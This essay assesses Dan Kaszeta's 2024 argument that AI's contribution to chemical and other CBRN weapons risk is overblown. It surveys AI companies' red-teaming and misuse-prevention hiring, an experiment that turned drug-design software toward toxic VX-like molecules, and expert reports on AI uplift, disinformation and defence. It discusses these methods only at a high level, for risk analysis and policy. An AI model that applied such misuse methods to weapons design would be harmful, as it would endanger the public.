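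No press interview with Kaszeta about AI has come to light, nor has any later work on AI for a developer or government. This is weak evidence that he did none, since his name could appear in the acknowledgements of a later system card. People who do this work also tend to say little about it. None of the testers Gaulkin contacted disclosed details of the tests, and Sarah Shoker, who led the work on weapons at OpenAI, said the company had tried to inform well-meaning readers without informing "bad actors".

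Kaszeta probably worked on chemical weapons in the GPT-4 tests, but the evidence doesn't show that he was an OpenAI adviser or had a say in whether the company released the model.

### From short contracts to permanent jobs

OpenAI paid for this kind of expertise by the hour in 2022, but by 2026 AI companies were advertising full-time jobs for people who had it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was recruiting a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" in March. A BBC report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline adds that applicants needed at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and knowledge of dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material. A recruitment site carried the advert, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High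 Yield Explosives* (2026), in late April. Kaszeta would meet much of the job description, but there is no evidence that he applied for the job or holds one like it.

By July Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Some were for analysts covering chemicals and explosives or nuclear weapons, and others dealt with financial scams and cybercrime. Salaries were in the middle to upper $200,000s. OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher specialising in biological and chemical risks.

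The new jobs involve writing policy as well as trying to make models misbehave. The person hired through OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* advert will write the rules for how models should respond to questions about chemistry and biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Those rules shape the training data, the tests and the systems that monitor users. It is hard to block help with weapons without also blocking drug research. An outside tester with 40 hours can point out a dangerous answer, but somebody has to update the rules for each new model.

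Companies still use outsiders. OpenAI has advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* with at least eight years of technical CBRN experience, whose duties include finding external experts and managing a programme that pays researchers to find weaknesses. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic went to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US government agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. Its staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs to help it distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. Government staff can draw on secret knowledge that a private consultant could not lawfully share with an AI company.

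Some critics think this work is itself risky. Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher and BBC presenter, asked whether it is ever safe to let AI systems handle sensitive information about chemicals and explosives, and noted that no treaty covers the practice. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company hires such experts to test its systems and strengthen its defences before releasing a model. Companies can hardly check whether a model gives dangerous answers without asking it dangerous questions, so some exposure is unavoidable. Hare's complaint that the work happens "out of sight" is harder to answer, because the companies still decide how much the public learns about the tests.

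## What does Kaszeta say AI changes, and does it hold up?

Kaszeta set out his views on AI in one long article, which European Security & Defence published in February 2024, eleven months after the release of GPT-4. He does not seem to have written about AI since. He asks whether AI makes CBRN weapons easier to get, whether it could cause accidents or help people fake attacks, and what it might do for defenders. He concludes that the worries are "slightly overblown".

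Some of his reasons depend on how well chatbots worked in 2023, and these are much weaker now. Others are that a poison is hard to make and spread, and that easier weapons are available. Better models weaken these reasons less.

### Designing poisons on paper

Much of the alarm Kaszeta was responding to began with a drug company's experiment. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against CBRN weapons, had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals of North Carolina to speak about how others might misuse its technology. The company had software that generates new molecules and scores them as possible medicines, with lower scores for those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, its scientists made the software reward predicted toxicity instead and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

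*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, the company's chief executive, presents the result, which was first published in 2022. In less than six hours the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data. The model predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. Ekins lists the White House, the OPCW and the FBI among those who got in touch, and recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers cut details that the scientists had already tried to keep vague.

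The experiment took place entirely on a computer, and nobody made the new molecules, tested them or checked whether a chemist could make them. Fabio Urbina, who ran the search, told the magazine Chemistry World that the predictions would include "a number of false positives", though he thought there was a real possibility that something on the list was more potent than VX. The best evidence for the model is that it rediscovered known weapons, but it could still be wrong about less familiar molecules.

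Kaszeta was unimpressed and calls such programs "everything generators", because nearly every compound is poisonous at some dose, even water. Simple code or a "modestly trained undergraduate" can list thousands of plausible structures, many of them useless. His example is promethium fluoride, which is almost certainly toxic but contains a metal so rare that Earth holds only 500 to 600 grams of it. He adds that nature and industry already supply plenty of poisons, so no one needs a computer to invent another.

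Other sceptics had already made this point. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) mocks the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons in the subtitle with the words "as if we didn't already have enough of them". Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are very toxic, so it is unclear whether more toxic ones would make any real difference.

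However, the argument that "everything is a poison" is too loose. In his chapter on chemical weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), Marc-Michael Blum criticises the investor Vijay Pande for dismissing the experiment on similar grounds, and his objection applies equally to Kaszeta. A chemical weapon must be exceptionally toxic and have the right physical properties for use as a weapon. States stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the Cold War, from which Blum infers that designing a good one may be as hard as designing a good drug. If so, software that can pick out the few promising candidates is far more useful than an undergraduate listing structures at random.

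Kaszeta also goes too far when he writes that all the small molecules are "already spoken for" and that new ones will probably be large, unwieldy solids. Several of the candidates closely resembled VX.

Kaszeta's claim that attackers do not need new poisons is better supported. Blum published a comment in 2022 called "No chemical killer AI (yet)", and he still thinks terrorists are unlikely to spend scarce resources on inventing an agent. A government might, if it wanted an agent that investigators would not recognise.

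### From a design to a product

Kaszeta's second argument is that manufacturing a chemical takes much more than a diagram of its molecule. When he asked a chatbot how to make one and what tools he would need, he got "interesting but not terribly useful results". He wrote that AI would point somebody towards some poisons, but so would a library.

That was a reasonable description of the chatbots he tried, but relying on it now would be unwise. Fifteen experts spent 2025 studying the question for OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They concluded that AI tools can reduce the time and expertise needed to plan how to make a chemical. Would-be poisoners have also needed experience that is hard to write down, such as knowing what to do when a reaction goes wrong. The experts expect AI to reduce that need, particularly as newer systems can pursue a goal for long periods with little guidance.

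The group was also concerned about laboratories in which robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. The customer never handles the chemicals, so authorities who watch only for suspicious purchases could miss some of the activity. But the company running the laboratory does handle them, and it can check its customers' identities and record their orders. For now, automated laboratories are mostly used in advanced research. The group relied on published work and 26 presentations, which are good evidence of where the technology is heading but don't measure how much it would help an amateur.

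Kaszeta assumes that materials will remain an obstacle even if information becomes easier to find. Jogalekar (2025) disputes this in *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Jogalekar credits controls on precursors for the lack of any publicly documented attempt by an amateur to make a nerve agent, but argues that AI tools built for ordinary chemistry could weaken this physical barrier by helping somebody find substitutes that the controls do not cover.

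This is plausible, and it is the best reason to doubt that Kaszeta's argument will hold indefinitely. But Jogalekar gives no example of this happening. A method that looks sound on a computer may fail in the laboratory or poison the person trying it. Using a substitute would not get around the Chemical Weapons Convention either. As Blum points out, the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so it covers newly invented ones too. The official lists are mainly a guide to what inspectors and suppliers should watch for, and they change slowly. Jogalekar notes that Novichok agents were added 27 months after their first use.

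*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, reached a calmer conclusion. It drew on a year of interviews, a survey and a workshop with weapons specialists, funded by the US Defense Department. Bajema and Zarka expect "incremental gains" for chemical weapons. AI could speed up research and help with later stages, but people would still need to obtain large quantities of precursors, handle them safely and avoid detection. Many interviewees said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

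Jogalekar and the Vienna researchers, Bajema and Zarka, disagree less than their titles suggest. Jogalekar claims only that AI makes the making and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable", and Bajema and Zarka accept that AI may slightly lower the barrier for newcomers. They differ over how much a small change matters. The Vienna study rests on expert opinion, and Bajema and Zarka warn that their assessment could soon be out of date.

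Making a poison is only part of an attack. Jogalekar thinks agents such as sarin are easy to deliver once somebody has them, but two cases Blum describes suggest that other poisons are not. Islamic State had money and territory and made poor-quality sulfur mustard, but never used it to much effect because it could not turn it into a proper weapon. In Germany in 2018, a supporter of the group with no laboratory experience produced a small amount of ricin by following instructions from contacts online. Police arrested him before he could use it, and Blum doubts that his plan for spreading it would have worked. A chatbot could in principle have replaced the online contacts, so the German case suggests that instructions can help a beginner more than Kaszeta's library card remark implies, but may not be enough for a successful attack.

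Testing chatbots on chemistry would give better evidence, but developers have concentrated on biology. In January 2025, Blum knew of no public study of AI and chemical weapons risk apart from the drug company's experiment, which only touched on it. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, published in September 2024, covered only biological threats because, it said, these had the lowest barriers to entry. Blum called that reasoning "highly debateable and probably wrong". In *Mind the Chemical Gap* (2026), the unsigned blog osint4cbrne similarly complained that OpenAI treats chemical and biological risk as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both, although the two kinds of weapon need different materials and supply chains.

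*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a New York Times report that public chatbots had given biosecurity experts strikingly detailed suggestions about acquiring and using dangerous pathogens. The users were experts, as in the GPT-4 tests, so the result may not apply to beginners. Still, Kaszeta's description of chatbots as "not terribly useful" is out of date. For chemistry, there is too little public evidence to say how much has changed.

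### Knowledge locked in archives

Kaszeta's third argument is that AI models lack access to much of the really useful knowledge from the big state weapons programmes, because it is on paper in locked archives or has been lost. He compares this to asking an AI for a chocolate cheesecake recipe. It can draw on thousands of cookbooks and web pages, but not on your grandmother's handwritten recipe in a desk drawer. Researchers can consult some notes by the German scientists who invented nerve agents, but the notes are handwritten and nobody has put them online.

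One of the two obstacles Kaszeta combines here has largely gone. In 2024 he could reasonably doubt that a model would be able to read old handwriting or a blurry scan of a Czech newspaper. Many models now work with images as well as text, and Bajema and Zarka say that AI can help people search historical records for forgotten methods.

Better models do not solve the problem of access, because a model cannot learn from a page that nobody has scanned. Bajema and Zarka also emphasise that the relevant data is often secret or unobtainable, and that AI gives unreliable answers without it. But governments that own the archives could train a model on their own secret records, and the Vienna study's experts expected capable states with classified data to gain the most from AI.

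The missing papers would be most valuable to somebody trying to repeat what the state programmes did, which was to make, store and load weapons in bulk. Someone planning a single poisoning needs much less, as Kaszeta partly concedes with his library card remark. A model that reasons well about chemistry may be able to fill some of the gaps left by the missing papers, but it can't give its user hands-on skill.

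### Faked attacks

Kaszeta is much more worried about false evidence. He had spent years dealing with doubtful reports of chemical attacks, and the article gives several examples of false claims. After the 2020 explosion at Beirut's port, some people claimed it was nuclear. In Ukraine, somebody passed off very old chemical test kits as samples of sarin. After a chemical accident in Ohio, social media users wrongly described the fumes as mustard gas.

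None of these needed AI. Until recently, fakers mostly reused old pictures, and anyone could expose them by searching for the original, but an AI-generated image has no original to find. Kaszeta also worried about invented laboratory data, citing a case reported in Nature in November 2023. He asked what would have happened in Beirut if somebody had used AI to make up radiation readings.

This part of the article still holds up, since the tools for making false pictures and documents have improved. Researchers on the University of Sussex's *Calming the storm* project also warn that AI-generated falsehoods could obscure the truth in legal investigations of alleged attacks and damage trust between states. Bajema and Zarka add that disinformation could spread panic and magnify the psychological effect of a small attack. Neither source, however, gives an example of AI being used to fake a chemical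 attack.

Fakes can also help the guilty, because they make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fabricated. Russia's envoy made that charge against Ukraine's tear gas investigation. The best protection is physical samples with a record of who has handled them, which Kaszeta asked for in Ukraine. That is why he worries about invented laboratory results as well as invented videos. A laboratory can test a second sample only if somebody has collected and kept one.

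Kaszeta suggests watermarking AI-generated material so that people can recognise it. This would catch careless users of commercial tools, but it would do little against a government or anyone else who can run a model without the watermark, and they are the most likely to fake a chemical attack well.

### Accidents and uses in defence

Kaszeta gives less space to industrial accidents. A toxic leak does the same harm whether a terrorist or a faulty control system causes it, so he regards AI in chemical plants, nuclear power stations and transport as a CBRN safety issue. In 2024 he thought regulators had the risk fairly well contained, but admitted that outsiders can see little of what companies do. The OPCW's experts have since reported that the chemical industry's use of AI is growing rapidly, and they list over-reliance on automated outputs as one way people could cause unintended harm. This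 supports his call for vigilance but is not evidence that accidents have become more common.

He also expects AI to help defenders, mainly through specialised tools rather than general chatbots. He first proposes using it to find secret weapons programmes. An AI tool could search the careers and publications of thousands of scientists and flag, for example, that ten specialists in the relevant chemistry had all stopped publishing. Governments and international bodies are now moving in this direction. The OPCW's experts recommend using AI to check states' declarations for inconsistencies, with people making the final judgement. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an announcement that AI will support compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons.

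The difficulty will be false alarms, because secret programmes are rare and scientists often stop publishing when they retire or change jobs. According to osint4cbrne, existing chemistry tests measure a model's knowledge of dangerous facts or its refusal to reveal them, but not its ability to spot a weapons programme in public records. Nobody will know how far to trust the results until someone runs such a test.

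Kaszeta's second proposal is to use AI to help predict where a hazard will spread. As a young officer he made such predictions by drawing triangles on a paper map by red torchlight. The most advanced centres now use supercomputers and large teams of scientists. AI could gather weather readings and other data and feed them into the existing models, which seems a modest and realistic use. Bajema and Zarka point out that attackers could benefit from similar forecasts.

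The third is managing sensors. Armies and cities could afford to install thousands of detectors, but specialists struggle to interpret so many readings. AI could compare them with wind and temperature data, discard false alarms and warn only the people in danger. The OPCW's experts agree that models built for the purpose could make detection faster and more sensitive, but want independent checks of their performance.

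### Are the worries overblown?

Kaszeta bases his overall verdict less on AI than on his long-held view that these weapons cost more and work less reliably than conventional ones, and depend on the weather. He argues that terrorists will still find guns and explosives far easier, whatever a chatbot tells them. He adds that defensive measures have more than matched most of the threats, and that this "will not change".

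The comparison with conventional weapons is his strongest argument, because it would hold even if chatbots gave perfect answers. Bajema and Zarka independently reach the same view. They criticise other analysts for focusing on what AI makes possible and neglecting whether anyone would choose to do it, and they note that most attackers stick to methods they know.

But the argument works best for battlefields and mass killing. Blum thinks large-scale chemical warfare is probably gone for good and expects states to use small amounts for assassination or sabotage, or less lethal chemicals such as tear gas. A government may poison an exile because poison is frightening or easy to deny, even if artillery would be cheaper. Cost and weather hardly matter for such uses, and modest help from AI might make a difference.

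Kaszeta is also too confident about defence. Masks and filtered air protect prepared soldiers, but the commuters in Tokyo and the families in Ghouta had neither. Blum adds that AI could help someone develop agents that get past existing protection or medical treatment. That is still speculative, but it is a reason not to assume defenders will always have the advantage.

"Slightly overblown" was still a fair judgement of the public alarm in early 2024, much of which treated a list of molecules as if it were a stockpile. It is harder to defend as a judgement of the risk in late 2026, because AI has become better at helping with planning and may weaken the controls that some physical barriers depend on. There is no good evidence that AI has made chemical attacks easy.

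Despite his verdict, Kaszeta still thinks AI needs safeguards. He compares it to cars, which need seatbelts and crash standards, but admits that few people know what the equivalents for AI would be. He wants developers to take responsibility for making their products safe, partly through red teaming, and wants governments and standards bodies to draw up codes of conduct and regulations.

Blum is more cautious about regulation. He advised the European Union to prepare further rules on AI and weapons but to wait before imposing them, since the risks were unclear and bad rules would be hard to change. He wanted faster research first, including better red teaming, which he thought was still at an early stage for CBRN risks. The OPCW's experts would start with the companies that sell specialised chemistry software, some of which do little or nothing to check who uses it. They suggest verifying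 customers, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals and testing tools for dangerous abilities before release. Kaszeta says little about such companies in his article, and safeguards on general chatbots would not cover their software.
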